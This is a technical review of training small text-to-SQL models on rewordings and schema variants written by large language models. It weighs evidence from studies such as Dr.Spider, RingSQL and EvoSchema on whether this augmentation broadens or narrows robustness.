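# Training small models on adversarial examples written by large language models, and whether this widens or narrows what they can handle

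## The method, and what it means to cover more inputs

A large language model can write training examples for a smaller model. People do this to help the smaller model cope with inputs that its original training set lacks, such as questions in unfamiliar words, databases with unfamiliar column names, or messages written to slip past a filter. The technique is a form of data augmentation, the practice of adding artificial examples to an existing training set. Text-to-SQL, the task of translating a question into a database query, shows on a small scale why anyone would want it. Suppose a database has two tables:

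```
singer(singer_id, name, age)
song(song_id, title, release_year, singer_id)
```

A user asks, "What is the name of the youngest singer with a song released in 2014?" The query that counts as the correct answer, the gold SQL, joins the tables, keeps the 2014 songs, sorts by age and returns one name:

```
SELECT singer.name
FROM singer JOIN song ON song.singer_id = singer.singer_id
WHERE song.release_year = 2014
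ORDER BY singer.age LIMIT 1
```

Most of the words in the query also appear in the question, so a model trained only on questions like this can do well by matching words to column names. If the user instead asks, "Who is the youngest singer with a 2014 song?", the gold SQL is the same, but the question no longer contains "name" or "released". And if the database's owner replaces the column `age` with `birthyear`, the original question needs a query that sorts by birth year in descending order.

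*Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows that changes this small break real models. It altered questions and databases from Spider, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, and tested models trained on the original version. Picard, the most accurate of them at the time, could list the three youngest winners in a table of tennis matches, but failed when the column `winner_name` was renamed `champ_name`. It also confused the winner's name with the winner's age when the question was reworded with "Who". When `birthyear` replaced the `age` column for a question about singers, Picard still sorted by `age`, which no longer existed, though it handled the same replacement correctly for a question about pets.

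New names affect the largest current models much less. *LuthorSQL* (Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2026) renamed every table and column in eight databases and reworded the questions. An agent built on Claude Opus 5.5, which could query the database before answering, scored 72.88% on the questions passed to it, compared with 72.32% with the original names. Changes of structure seem to affect large models more. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande, 2026) stored the same data under several equivalent table layouts, and large language models often wrote queries that returned very different answers.

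### The four steps, and why people train a small model

The first step is to choose seed examples, which are existing labelled examples such as the singer question with its gold SQL. A large language model, the generator, then writes variants of them. Each variant contains a perturbation, a deliberate change to the input such as a new wording or a renamed column. A variant that keeps the question but changes the layout of tables and columns is called a schema variant. A filter then discards variants whose stated answer is wrong or doubtful. Finally, the student, usually a much smaller model, trains on the seeds and the remaining variants together.

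Some filters use a natural language inference (NLI) model, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Chang and colleagues used one to remove rewordings that no longer meant the same as the original question.

Thaker and Bresler (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation with Structured Chain-of-Thought for Text-to-SQL*, used a version of the procedure in which the generator writes worked answers instead of new questions. They took questions from BIRD, a benchmark of large, messy real databases, and grouped them by the structure of the SQL. GPT-4o wrote a step-by-step plan and a query for each question, and they kept only answers whose query ran and returned the correct result, until they had 1,000. After training on these answers, the 4-billion-parameter student's score on a BIRD test set rose from 17.0% to 45.0%, compared with 53.6% for GPT-4o.

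The generator was still the better of the two, but one reason to use the small model instead is cost. Memon and colleagues calculate that an Opus 5.5 agent answering 10,000 questions a day, at about two cents each, costs over $70,000 a year at list price. Their own 7-billion-parameter model takes 0.84 seconds a question on a single graphics processor, compared with about four seconds for the agent, and a compressed version runs on a laptop. The small model is clearly less accurate, with 59.05% correct on 796 held-out questions against the agent's 77.26%. But in a sample of 400 questions, it correctly answered 228 of the 311 that the agent got right. The small model can therefore answer when it is confident and pass the remaining questions to the agent. On 227 questions over new databases, this cut the bill by a third at the same accuracy.

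The other reason is privacy. Many organisations cannot send their data, or even their table names, to an outside provider, as *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) notes, so they have to choose among models they can run themselves. Those models tend to be more fragile. In *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* (2025), the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 fell from 77.1% to 66.9% when Spider's questions were paraphrased, and a smaller model's score fell further.

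### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Researchers call many of these generated examples adversarial, but not all use the word in the same sense. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) collects published definitions that differ even on whether an adversarial change may alter the input's meaning.

An adversarial example, in the oldest sense, is an input that has been altered without changing its correct answer. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) writes it as x′ = x + η, where η is the worst-case perturbation of the input x that leaves its true class unchanged. It tests invariance, meaning whether the model gives the same answer to x and x′. In images, η can be too faint to see. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) points out that a changed word is always visible, so a "small" change to text has to mean one that keeps the meaning.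 The reworded singer question fits this sense, except that nobody searched for the most damaging wording. The database with `birthyear` also fits if we consider only the query's result and not its text, which has to change.

An example can also be called adversarial because a particular model gets it wrong, even if it is an ordinary, unaltered question from a user. Scores on such examples are easy to misread. If a student answers 9,900 of 10,000 questions correctly and someone builds a test from the other 100, the student scores 0% on that test. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) argues that absolute scores on test sets of this kind are meaningless as measures of what a model can do.

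The last kind of input comes from an attacker, someone who wants the system to fail. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), people tried to beat a classifier that detects offensive messages. The researchers collected 1,000 of these attempts in each of three rounds and retrained the classifier on each round. An attacker can respond to the retraining, so the inputs the system needs to handle keep changing.

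The meanings of "adversarial example" overlap, since a message that gets past a classifier is also one that the classifier gets wrong. But the requirements for generating each kind of example differ. A rewording that preserves the meaning can keep the seed's answer, whether or not it is hard for the student. A question kept because the student failed needs its answer checked again, because the student can also appear to fail when the gold answer is wrong. A generated attack is useful only to the extent that it resembles what attackers send.

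### Three kinds of accuracy

The usual score in text-to-SQL is execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the predicted query returns the same result as the gold SQL. It is somewhat lenient because, as *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) observes, two different queries can return the same result by coincidence, especially on small databases. If only one singer in the example has a 2014 song, a query that doesn't sort by age still passes.

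A student's test score measures different things depending on where the questions come from. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out examples collected in the same way as the training set. Perturbation robustness is accuracy on altered versions of familiar test examples. Chang and colleagues report it both as accuracy after the change and as the share of previously correct answers that stay correct. Averaged over their 17 kinds of perturbation, Picard's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 65.9%, and 83.0% of its correct answers stayed correct. The largest drop, from 88.7% to 43.7%, came from replacing columns with equivalent ones, such as `age` with `birthyear`.

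Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is accuracy on data collected independently of the training set and unlike it. New databases alone do not quite meet this standard. Thaker and Bresler set aside a quarter of their databases as "out-of-domain", which tests the student on unseen tables, but the questions still come from the same benchmark and are phrased in similar ways. A student can also improve on perturbations without improving on OOD data, because it may learn to undo the rewordings its generator tends to produce and gain nothing on independently written questions.

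### How adding examples can narrow coverage

Coverage is how much of the range of inputs a model receives in use is represented by similar examples in its training data. By this measure, augmentation cannot reduce coverage, because all the original examples remain. But the student is trained to lower its average error over the whole set, and each type of input counts toward that average in proportion to its share of the examples.

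*Improving Generalization in Semantic Parsing by Increasing Natural Language Variation* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) roughly doubled the Spider training set of 7,000 examples with rewordings from ChatGPT. The example below starts with the same number of real examples, but its other numbers are invented. Suppose 2% of the real examples are of some rare type, and the generator produces that type only 0.2% of the time because it favours typical outputs, a tendency known as mode collapse.

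| | Examples | Rare type | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 7,000 | 140 | 2.0% |
| Generated | 7,000 | 14 | 0.2% |
| Combined | 14,000 | 154 | 1.1% |

The student now has 14 more rare examples, but the type's share of the training data has fallen by nearly half. In general, n real examples with share p and m generated ones with share q give a combined share of (np + mq)/(n + m), which is below p whenever q is. Generating more examples lowers the share further, to 0.36% with 70,000 generated examples.

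How much this hurts depends partly on the training budget. If the student trains on a fixed number of examples, say 10,000, it gets 110 of the rare type instead of 200. If it makes a fixed number of passes through the larger set, it trains on each rare example as often as before, and the only change is that more examples of other types also influence it. Giving each rare example about 1.8 times the weight would restore the type to its 2% share, if someone can recognise the type.

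There is evidence that competition alone can matter. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and trained small language models from scratch. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the mixture or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. At 20%, longer training did not help, even after the model had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times. They argue that training uses a model's limited capacity where it reduces average error most, so a small model can fail to learn material that a larger one would learn from the same mixture. The biographies contained arbitrary facts, which have little in common with web text. A sharp threshold is less likely for a rare type of SQL query, because it shares most of its parts with common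 ones.

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe the same drift as a distance between the training data and the test data. Adding data from a less similar source to a small dataset that resembles the test data can move the mixture away from the test data, which raises the theoretical upper limit on the error. They checked this on models that predict deaths in intensive care. The score measures how reliably a model ranks patients who died above patients who survived (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). For one hospital, a model trained only on its own records scored 0.842. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised the score to 0.855, and adding records from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Adding the most similar hospitals also cut accuracy for the worst-served group of patients from 0.750 to 0.500, though the groups were small. These records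 were all real, but a generator is also an added source, and nobody knows in advance how far its examples are from users' inputs.

Generated data can also raise a rare type's share of the training set, if the generator produces that type more often than it occurs in the real data. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) reports such a case in detecting security flaws in code. Passwords written into a program had only 21 examples, and generated examples raised accuracy on that flaw from 0.60 to 0.83. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), synthetic cases raised coverage of the very rarest diseases from 3.5% to 32.84%. Memon and colleagues kept 5,483 generated questions aimed at rare query structures in their final training set. In a separate trial, they added 33,000 rows written by language models and gained half a point, but dropped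 the rows because the gain was below the threshold they had set beforehand. They do not report what the targeted questions contributed on their own, so the contrast is only suggestive.

Rarity also does not fully explain whether added examples help. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) found that the number of patients from a group in an added data source did not predict how accuracy changed for that group. Generated examples may be too easy. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026), generated images that were correct and close to the real ones tended to be ones the classifier could already handle. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) attributes one success to outside information about the population the model would be used on, and adds that checking for success requires labelled examples from that population.

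Dilution is the least obvious route to a narrower student. There are three others, and reweighting the rare examples fixes none of them.

- Generated data can replace real data. In the illustration, that leaves 14 rare examples out of 7,000. Making more does not obviously compensate: in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), models trained over successive generations on purely synthetic clinical text, and raising the volume to 25,000 samples gave little protection. Repeated generations are a harsher test than a single round of replacement.

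- The generated answers can be wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection*, make it a condition of useful synthetic data that its errors do not offset what it adds. Errors come easily in text-to-SQL. When Chang and colleagues asked people to reword Spider questions, only 270 of the 500 results kept the original meaning. A rare type is especially exposed: if all 14 generated examples in the illustration were wrong, the student would see one false answer for every ten true ones.

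- The generated examples can carry a new surface cue, a feature that predicts the answer without being part of the task. Spider already has one in the overlap between question words and column names. A generator might add another, for instance by starting every question that needs two tables with "Which". A student that learns this rule does well until a user starts such a question differently. A test set from the same generator would not reveal the problem, because it contains the same cue. This is a practical risk with a tool like SQL2NL, which rewrites questions from their gold SQL and which *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* recommends both for testing models and for producing their training data.

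## Rewriting questions while keeping the answer

A reworded question is the easiest perturbation to produce because the database and the gold SQL can stay the same. Saparina and Lapata tried this on Spider, whose questions share many words with the column names. Its question writers knew SQL and could see the tables, so they often spelled out details that an ordinary user would leave out.

This is an early result, obtained with the March 2023 version of ChatGPT as the generator and students built on T5, a language model from 2020. It is still worth studying closely because Saparina and Lapata also varied the instructions they gave the generator and tested each resulting student on questions from an independent source.

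### Seven instructions

Spider's training set contains 3,981 distinct queries. For each one, ChatGPT wrote two new questions, each under an instruction picked at random from a list of seven. It saw the instruction and the original question, but not the SQL or the database. The instructions cover four kinds of operation:

| Operation | Instructions | Rewrites | Original question | Rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
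| Deletion | Simplify; hide unnecessary details | 1,910 | Find the personal names of students not enrolled in any course. | Find names of unenrolled students. |
| Substitution | Use synonyms; substitute some words | 2,601 | How many students enrolled in class ACCT-211? | How many pupils registered for course ACCT-211? |
| Rewriting | Express it in different ways; follow five examples | 2,321 | What are the names of body builders whose total score is higher than 300? | Who are the body builders with a score over 300? |
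| Paraphrase | Paraphrase | 1,130 | Return the categories of music festivals that have the result "Awarded". | List the categories of music festivals that have been recognized with awards. |

All 7,962 rewrites cost about $7.50. Saparina and Lapata measured how close each one stayed to its original by comparing numerical representations of the two sentences, and the average similarity was 0.88 out of 1. They tried discarding the least similar rewrites, but the students did best when trained on all of them. They read 100 rewrites and found six that were wrong. If that sample is typical, roughly 480 of the new examples have a wrong answer. In one of their published samples, for example, the gold SQL lists the membership cards held by members in both Hartford and Waterbury, but the rewrite is a yes-or-no question about whether any card is valid for residents of both towns.

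They trained three student models on the enlarged set. T5-3B, with 3 billion parameters, writes the SQL directly. Picard is the same model with a check that blocks invalid SQL as the model writes it. RESDSQL selects the relevant tables and columns, drafts the query's keywords, and then fills in the rest.

Accuracy changed by less than one point for all three students on Spider's own development questions, which share the style of the original training set. It rose by 3.2 to 4.3 points on the reworded questions in Dr.Spider. It also rose on two datasets that others had collected independently, by 2.7 to 6.0 points on GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography, and by 2.3 to 3.0 points on KaggleDBQA, which has 272 questions about eight real-world databases. The one clear exception was RESDSQL's accuracy on a separate set of GeoQuery development questions, which fell from 59.7% to 54.1%,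 while the other two students gained four or five points.

ChatGPT did worse than any of these students when it had to write the SQL itself, getting 20.9% correct on GeoQuery. A generator for this method needs to be good at rewording questions, but not at answering them.

### How Dr.Spider's reworded questions were made

The gain on Dr.Spider is hard to interpret without knowing where its questions came from. Chang and colleagues asked crowd workers for five rewordings of each of 100 Spider questions. The workers saw a short description of the database instead of its tables, so they would not copy the column names. Experts then sorted the usable rewordings into nine categories. In one, a synonym replaces a column's name. In another, a phrase such as "which teachers" implies the column "name", so the question doesn't have to mention it.

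OPT, a language model with 66 billion parameters, wrote the final test questions. It produced 20 rewordings of each original question, following five of the human examples for each category. An NLI model and a set of rules removed unsuitable rewordings, and annotators who knew SQL reviewed the rest. They judged that 63% of these kept the original meaning and fitted their category. This left 7,593 reworded questions, all about Spider's databases and paired with Spider's gold SQL.

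Language models wrote both the training rewrites and the test questions. They were different models, and the human examples kept OPT close to how people actually reword questions. But the two sets share some kinds of change. RESDSQL's accuracy rose most, from 63.9% to 76.3%, in the category where a phrase implies the column, and ChatGPT's rewrite of the body-builder question makes exactly this kind of change.

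GeoQuery questions, by contrast, are short and rely on background knowledge. For example, a query for "what is the largest city in the smallest state in the usa" is correct only if it ranks cities by population and states by area.

### One instruction against seven

To find out which rewrites helped, Saparina and Lapata trained T5-3B again on each kind of operation separately. They also made a set the same size as the mixture of seven, using a single general instruction that asked ChatGPT for different ways of expressing the question.

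Two older sources of rewordings served as comparisons, again with the same number of examples. In Spider-Syn, people replaced words with synonyms. MT-TEQL changes questions by rule, and the version used here altered their openings and how they refer to operations such as counting or averaging.

| Training data for T5-3B | Dr.Spider, reworded questions | GeoQuery, correct out of 182 | KaggleDBQA |
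| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spider only | 58.9% | 99 (54.4%) | 27.3% |
| With all seven instructions | 63.2% | 110 (60.4%) | 30.3% |
| With one general instruction | 60.4% | 74 (40.7%) | 29.2% |
| With deletion only | 59.7% | 102 (56.0%) | 28.7% |
| With substitution only | 62.9% | 102 (56.0%) | 31.2% |
| With rewriting only | 62.3% | 98 (53.8%) | 27.4% |
| With paraphrase only | 61.4% | 76 (41.8%) | 25.9% |
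| With Spider-Syn | 59.2% | 90 (49.5%) | 27.0% |
| With MT-TEQL | 62.0% | 87 (47.8%) | 29.2% |

Training on questions rewritten with one general instruction raised the student's accuracy on Dr.Spider, the perturbation test, by 1.5 points, but the student lost 25 of its 99 previously correct answers on GeoQuery. Paraphrases alone had much the same effect. Testing only on Dr.Spider would have suggested that augmentation had made these students better at handling unfamiliar questions.

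The one-instruction student improved on Dr.Spider's reworded questions, but it improved more on the original wordings of those questions, so the gap between the two widened from 11.4 to 15.4 points. With all seven instructions, the gap narrowed to 9.9.

The GeoQuery test has only 182 questions, though. A rough calculation that treats two students' scores as independent suggests that chance in the choice of questions could easily produce a difference of 18 between equally good students. The loss of 25 exceeds that, but the gain of 11 from the full mixture does not. All the questions also concern a single database, so a student that misreads one common phrase can get many of them wrong.

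The baseline is also a problem, because Saparina and Lapata did not train the unaugmented T5-3B themselves. They used a version that other researchers had released, and trained their own students with a smaller batch size to save compute. Some of the difference from 99 could come from that. The comparison between 110 and 74 avoids this problem and is the most informative in the table, because the generator, the seeds and the number of examples were the same and only the instructions differed. But Saparina and Lapata report a single score for each setting and mention no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much the scores would change with a different random seed.

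On KaggleDBQA, the one-instruction student did slightly better than the student without augmentation, which also weakens any general conclusion. The evidence for narrowing is therefore a large loss on one independent dataset, against a small gain on the other.

### Why the paraphrases stayed close, and why mixing helped

When asked for a paraphrase, ChatGPT usually kept the details, style and structure of the original. The music-festival rewrite above, for example, changes several words but keeps the original's structure. Saparina and Lapata count this as an advantage because keeping everything is the safest way to preserve the meaning. But it also gives the student thousands more questions in Spider's explicit style.

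This may explain the loss on GeoQuery, although nobody tested it directly. A student that trains on more explicit questions may rely even more on matching words to column names, and GeoQuery's short questions contain few words to match. The student trained only on deletions, which shorten the questions, lost nothing on GeoQuery.

No single operation was best on every dataset. Substitution gave the highest score on KaggleDBQA, but none of the four reached the mixture's 110 on GeoQuery. The mixture also included 1,130 paraphrases, so the other operations apparently made up for any harm the paraphrases did. The single-operation rows are harder to compare than the one-instruction row because Saparina and Lapata do not report how many examples each operation contributed.

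The number of examples cannot explain the difference between one instruction and seven. The problem also does not seem specific to text from language models. The student answered fewer GeoQuery questions correctly when trained with Spider-Syn's hand-made synonyms or MT-TEQL's rules than with no augmentation. Their changes are narrow in a similar way. Chang and colleagues point out that replacing words one at a time can turn "hometown" into "birthplace", but will never produce "teachers who were born in".

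One comparison doesn't fit this account neatly. The student in the "rewriting" row lost only one GeoQuery question, even though the single general instruction was one of the two used for that row. The other instruction came with examples of more drastic changes, such as turning a question about which cities have the largest population into "Where do most people live?" Those examples may explain the smaller loss, or it may be due to variation between training runs.

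*Never the Number* (2026), an industry report, describes a team that made the opposite choice and standardised the trigger words across the training questions for its text-to-SQL system. The model became more consistent about which entities it accepted, but less tolerant of paraphrase. The team gives no figures for either effect.

Rewriting also affected how students copy values into queries. One ChatGPT rewrite shortens "San Francisco State University" to "SF State", while the gold SQL keeps the full name. Examples like this can teach a student that a value in the question may need changing before it goes into the query. T5-3B's accuracy on questions with reworded values rose from 46.4% to 53.0%. But Saparina and Lapata also examined 60 questions that T5-3B answered correctly before augmentation but not after. In about 10% of them, the augmented model had altered a value that it should have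 copied exactly.

### Newer generators and students

In later studies, generated rewordings still improve scores on reworded tests, but the gains still do not reliably carry over to other datasets. The newer evidence suggests that a lack of variety is not the only possible cause, and that inaccurate questions can also limit the gains.

Sterbentz, Cushing and colleagues (2026), in *RingSQL*, come closest to repeating the experiment. They generated SQL queries from templates and kept them fixed while varying the wording of the questions. Each template also provides an accurate but stiff question. In their full method, GPT-4o-mini rephrases that question, with three Spider examples to guide the style. In another version, GPT-4o-mini writes a question from the SQL without seeing the template's question. They trained the student, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, by reinforcement learning, with a reward that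 depended largely on whether its queries returned the right result.

| Questions used for training | Spider-Syn | Spider-Realistic | BIRD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.05% | 70.08% | 47.46% |
| Template questions, unchanged | 68.47% | 71.26% | 52.87% |
| Questions written from the SQL | 73.11% | 75.39% | 47.39% |
| Template questions, rephrased with examples | 72.24% | 73.62% | 53.13% |

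Spider-Realistic is a version of Spider's development questions without the explicit column names. Training on questions written from the SQL gave the best results on both reworded versions of Spider but made almost no difference on BIRD, where the student answered 728 of 1,534 questions correctly before training and 727 after. Training again helped on perturbation tests but not on a separately collected test, this time one more than eight times the size of GeoQuery.

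Low variety is an unlikely cause, because the questions written from the SQL were slightly more varied than those from the full method by Sterbentz and colleagues' measures. They were also less accurate, scoring 54 on an automatic measure of agreement with the template question, compared with 75 for the full method, and they got worse as the queries became more complex. The unchanged template questions were stiff and repetitive, yet they produced nearly all of the gain on BIRD. So accuracy seems to have mattered much more than natural wording on BIRD, though natural wording mattered more on the reworded Spider questions.

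The agreement score favours questions that start from the template, because it uses the template as its reference. Reinforcement learning is also especially sensitive to wrong answers, and when Sterbentz and colleagues tried the data with ordinary supervised training, the results were inconsistent. Saparina and Lapata used supervised training, so the explanation may apply less well to their older experiment.

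A fluent rewrite can lose part of a question without looking wrong. In one example from *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, the original question requests each continent's id, name and number of countries. The rewrite asks, "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?" A student model that returns only names and counts gives a reasonable answer, but it does not match the result of the gold SQL. *SQLStructEval* (2026) provides a useful checklist, since its manual review excluded any paraphrase that changed the selected columns, conditions, ordering or limits, or that became ambiguous.

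A newer generator does not reliably solve the problem. In *Text2SQL-Flow*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models the same 500 Spider examples and had each produce 1,000 new ones. Without the new examples, the student model scored 78.0% on Spider's test set and 50.3% on BIRD. With examples from GPT-3.5-Turbo, it scored 81.7% and 51.6%. Examples from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the best Spider score, 83.3%, but only 50.9% on BIRD, while those from GPT-4o gave 81.7% and 54.1%. The generators changed the SQL as well as the questions, so the comparison covers more than rewording.

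In a separate experiment, Cai and colleagues removed one group of question styles at a time, such as formal and colloquial tone, while keeping the total at 2,400 examples. No removal lowered any test score by more than two points. The choice of instructions had a much larger effect on T5-3B, but the tests here were Spider and BIRD, which had also supplied the seeds, so a loss like the one on GeoQuery could have gone unnoticed.

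Stronger students also have less to gain. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 77.56% on Spider-Syn before Sterbentz and colleagues trained it, already above the 70.8% that T5-3B reached with ChatGPT's rewrites. Their full method added 1.2 points to the 7B model's score, compared with 6.2 for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder.

Large models are still sensitive to wording. *SPENCE* (2026) ranked paraphrases by how far their sentence structure was from the original. On Spider, every model lost more accuracy as the distance grew, and each lost over 10 points on the most distant paraphrases. On SParC, a related benchmark, the closest paraphrases barely reduced accuracy. A generator that keeps to the original structure therefore gives the student little practice with the rewordings that cause most of the errors. Part of the drop on Spider may instead come from models having memorised its questions,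 which have been public since 2018.

Some evidence from question answering suggests that small models learn more than the habits of the model that wrote their training examples. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on difficult paraphrases of factual questions. Afterwards, Qwen3-8B gave more consistent answers to rewordings from both the original generator and three other models, mainly on questions it could already answer. *RoParQ* (2025) used similar training and found that larger models are usually more consistent across paraphrases, though gaps remain. Neither result shows whether the gains extend to questions that people wrote independently.

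In *Solid-SQL*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2024) used rewritten questions to train a student that only selects the relevant tables and columns. A larger model then writes the SQL. They report an average improvement of 11.6% over earlier systems on perturbed versions of Spider, but that figure covers the whole system, including a new way of choosing examples for the larger model's prompt.

Rewording questions does little to prepare a student for changes to the database. When Saparina and Lapata tested their students on databases with columns replaced by equivalent ones, T5-3B improved from 40.8% to 46.1% and RESDSQL from 40.1% to 41.4%, but Picard fell from 43.7% to 37.2%.

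## Changing the database schema under a fixed question

A generator can change the database instead of rewording the question, and the correct query may then look completely different. *Exploring Schema Generalizability of Text-to-SQL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the question "How many singers are there?" as an example. If the database has a table of singers, the query counts its rows. If it only has a table of songs with a `singer` column, the query counts the different names in that column. If singers are rows in a table of people, the query counts the people whose `identity` is "singer".

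A student can score well on the usual benchmarks without learning to tell these cases apart. Li and colleagues trained one model to predict a query's structure (whether it has a condition, a nested query and so on) from the question alone, and another to predict it from the question and the schema. Averaged over their tests, the first model got the whole structure right 79.3% of the time and the second 80.1%. On these benchmarks, the schema adds little beyond the names of tables and columns. Training on schema variants is meant to fix this by pairing the same question with several different queries.

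### Ten kinds of change

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSchema*, built a training set and a test set from BIRD by adding, removing, renaming, splitting and merging both columns and tables. Language models carry out the steps that need invention or judgement, and a program does the rest. For the training set, the work divides up like this:

| Change | New schema | Gold SQL |
| --- | --- | --- |
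| Add columns | GPT-3.5 invents names and data types | Stays the same |
| Remove columns | A program deletes columns that the query doesn't use | Stays the same |
| Rename columns | GPT-3.5 suggests names | New names replace the old ones |
| Split or merge columns | Claude 3.5 divides or combines names, addresses and dates | Claude 3.5 rewrites it |
| Add tables | A program adds other tables from the same database | Stays the same |
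| Remove tables | A program deletes a table that the query needs | A refusal takes its place |
| Rename tables | GPT-3.5 suggests names | New names replace the old ones |
| Split or merge tables | GPT-4 chooses the tables and redistributes their columns | GPT-4 rewrites it |

Another version of column removal deletes columns the query needs. The correct answer is then a sentence saying that the schema lacks the necessary information.

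Any of these changes can break the links between tables. A primary key identifies each row of a table, as `singer_id` does for singers in the report's first example. A foreign key is a column that refers to another table's key, as `singer_id` does in the table of songs. The program updates every foreign key that refers to a renamed column or table, and deletes any that refer to a removed one.

Adding columns leaves the gold SQL unchanged but can create a second correct answer. If a table already has a column `SEX` and the generator adds `gender`, a student could reasonably use either. GPT-3.5 is prompted to avoid names that mean the same as existing ones, but the automatic check afterwards only catches repeated names, so it would miss this case.

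### Merging two tables and rewriting the query

One BIRD question asks for the ID, sex and diagnosis of patients whose albumin level is below 3.5. The relevant part of the database is:

```
Patient(ID, SEX, Birthday, Diagnosis, ...)
Laboratory(ID, ALB, WBC, ...)
```

`Laboratory.ID` is a foreign key that refers to the patient, and `ALB` is the albumin level. The diagnosis and the albumin level are in different tables, so the gold SQL has to join them:

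```
SELECT DISTINCT Patient.ID, Patient.SEX, Patient.Diagnosis
FROM Patient JOIN Laboratory ON Laboratory.ID = Patient.ID
WHERE Laboratory.ALB < 3.5
```

GPT-4 merges the two tables into one, called `Patient_Laboratory`, and keeps a single copy of the shared ID. If both tables have another column with the same name, the prompt tells it to rename them so that they stay distinct. The new query no longer needs a join:

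```
SELECT DISTINCT ID, SEX, Diagnosis
FROM Patient_Laboratory
WHERE ALB < 3.5
```

The rewritten query is right, but the published schema wrongly declares the patient ID as the merged table's primary key. The original query needs `DISTINCT` only if a patient can have several laboratory records, and in that case the same ID appears in several rows of the merged table. The mistake doesn't affect this question, but a student model that relied on the key to count patients would count rows, and so count some patients more than once.

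In another variant, GPT-4 splits `Laboratory` into three tables, with albumin in `LabTest1` and the white blood cell count in `LabTest2`. The albumin query only needs a new table name, but a question about both measurements would need an extra join, and joining on the patient's ID alone could pair results from different visits.

Li and colleagues rewrote their gold SQL by rule instead. People first marked each Spider table as describing either a thing, such as an author, or a relationship, such as who wrote what. A program then made one of four changes to the schema, such as merging two tables or replacing a relationship table with foreign keys. It parsed the gold SQL into a syntax tree, which represents how the parts of the query fit together, and edited the tree to match the new schema. To check the rewrites, they ran the old query on the old database and the new query on the new one, and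 the results matched in about 90% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the split and merged tables from GPT-4 were of low quality. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since one comes from human judgement and the other from comparing results, but GPT-4's variants needed checking. Five annotators with SQL experience spent about 175 hours reviewing the 2,600 split and merged cases in the test set and correcting the queries where necessary.

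Nobody checked the training set, which contains 16,184 examples with split or merged tables. If the same rate applies there, about 4,900 of them are low quality, or roughly 7% of the 72,700 examples the students trained on. Some of these may still have correct queries, because a clumsy division of columns may also count as low quality.

### Accuracy with and without the variants

Zhang and colleagues trained four students of 7 to 8 billion parameters, once on BIRD's original examples and once on the originals and variants together. This is the execution accuracy of two of them:

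| Change in the test schema | Test questions | Code Llama, originals only | Code Llama, with variants | Llama 3, originals only | Llama 3, with variants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,068 | 58% | 57% | 55% | 51% |
| Add columns | 846 | 57% | 55% | 52% | 49% |
| Remove columns | 1,076 | 59% | 57% | 56% | 53% |
| Rename columns | 947 | 54% | 52% | 49% | 47% |
| Split columns | 37 | 41% | 62% | 38% | 49% |
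| Merge columns | 44 | 70% | 70% | 73% | 73% |
| Add tables | 1,014 | 40% | 58% | 37% | 52% |
| Rename tables | 1,063 | 56% | 55% | 52% | 50% |
| Split tables | 824 | 38% | 46% | 40% | 41% |
| Merge tables | 569 | 43% | 45% | 42% | 44% |

Code Llama's biggest percentage gain, on split columns, is eight more correct answers out of 37. The gain on added tables is much better supported, but it comes mostly from fixing a flaw in the baseline. The original training inputs contained only the tables each query needed, so the student models learned to join every table they were given and kept doing so when some were irrelevant. Real databases nearly always contain irrelevant tables, so the flaw matters, but fixing it doesn't require ten kinds of schema variant.

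Zhang and colleagues report an average over the rows, in which Code Llama rises from 52% to 56% and Llama 3 from 49% to 51%. This gives the 37 questions with split columns as much weight as the 1,014 with added tables. If each question counts equally, the gains shrink to about 2.5 points for Code Llama and half a point for Llama 3. On the questions without added tables, Code Llama's accuracy barely changes and Llama 3's falls by nearly two points.

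Llama 3 also lost four points on the original schemas, or about 43 questions. Of the other two students, Mistral lost one point and SQLCoder lost none. A few causes are possible, and the experiment can't separate them. The original examples made up only 13% of the enlarged training set, and some of the new examples were poor. The students trained on variants also trained for longer, because every student made six passes over its training set and theirs was nearly eight times as large.

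The errors look like noise. On a question about transactions paid in Czech koruna on a certain morning, the student with variants added a condition limiting transaction numbers to between 1 and 1,000. On another question, it left out the condition that a molecule is not carcinogenic.

People also graded the answers to up to 200 questions for each kind of change, since execution accuracy can accept a wrong query that happens to return the right result. Their grades confirmed the pattern for Code Llama, which averaged 57% when trained without variants and 62% with them. On the original schemas, it scored 65% without variants and 64% with them. GPT-4 scored 47% on the original schemas by execution accuracy, ten points below the student trained with variants, but 62% by human judgement, close to the student's 64%.

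An alternative to training on variants is to remove irrelevant tables and columns before the student reads the schema. When GPT-4o did this for the Code Llama student trained without variants, the graders' score on added tables rose from 46% to 57%, compared with 62% for the student trained on variants. But GPT-4o sometimes removed too much, and on merged columns the score fell from 70% to 66%.

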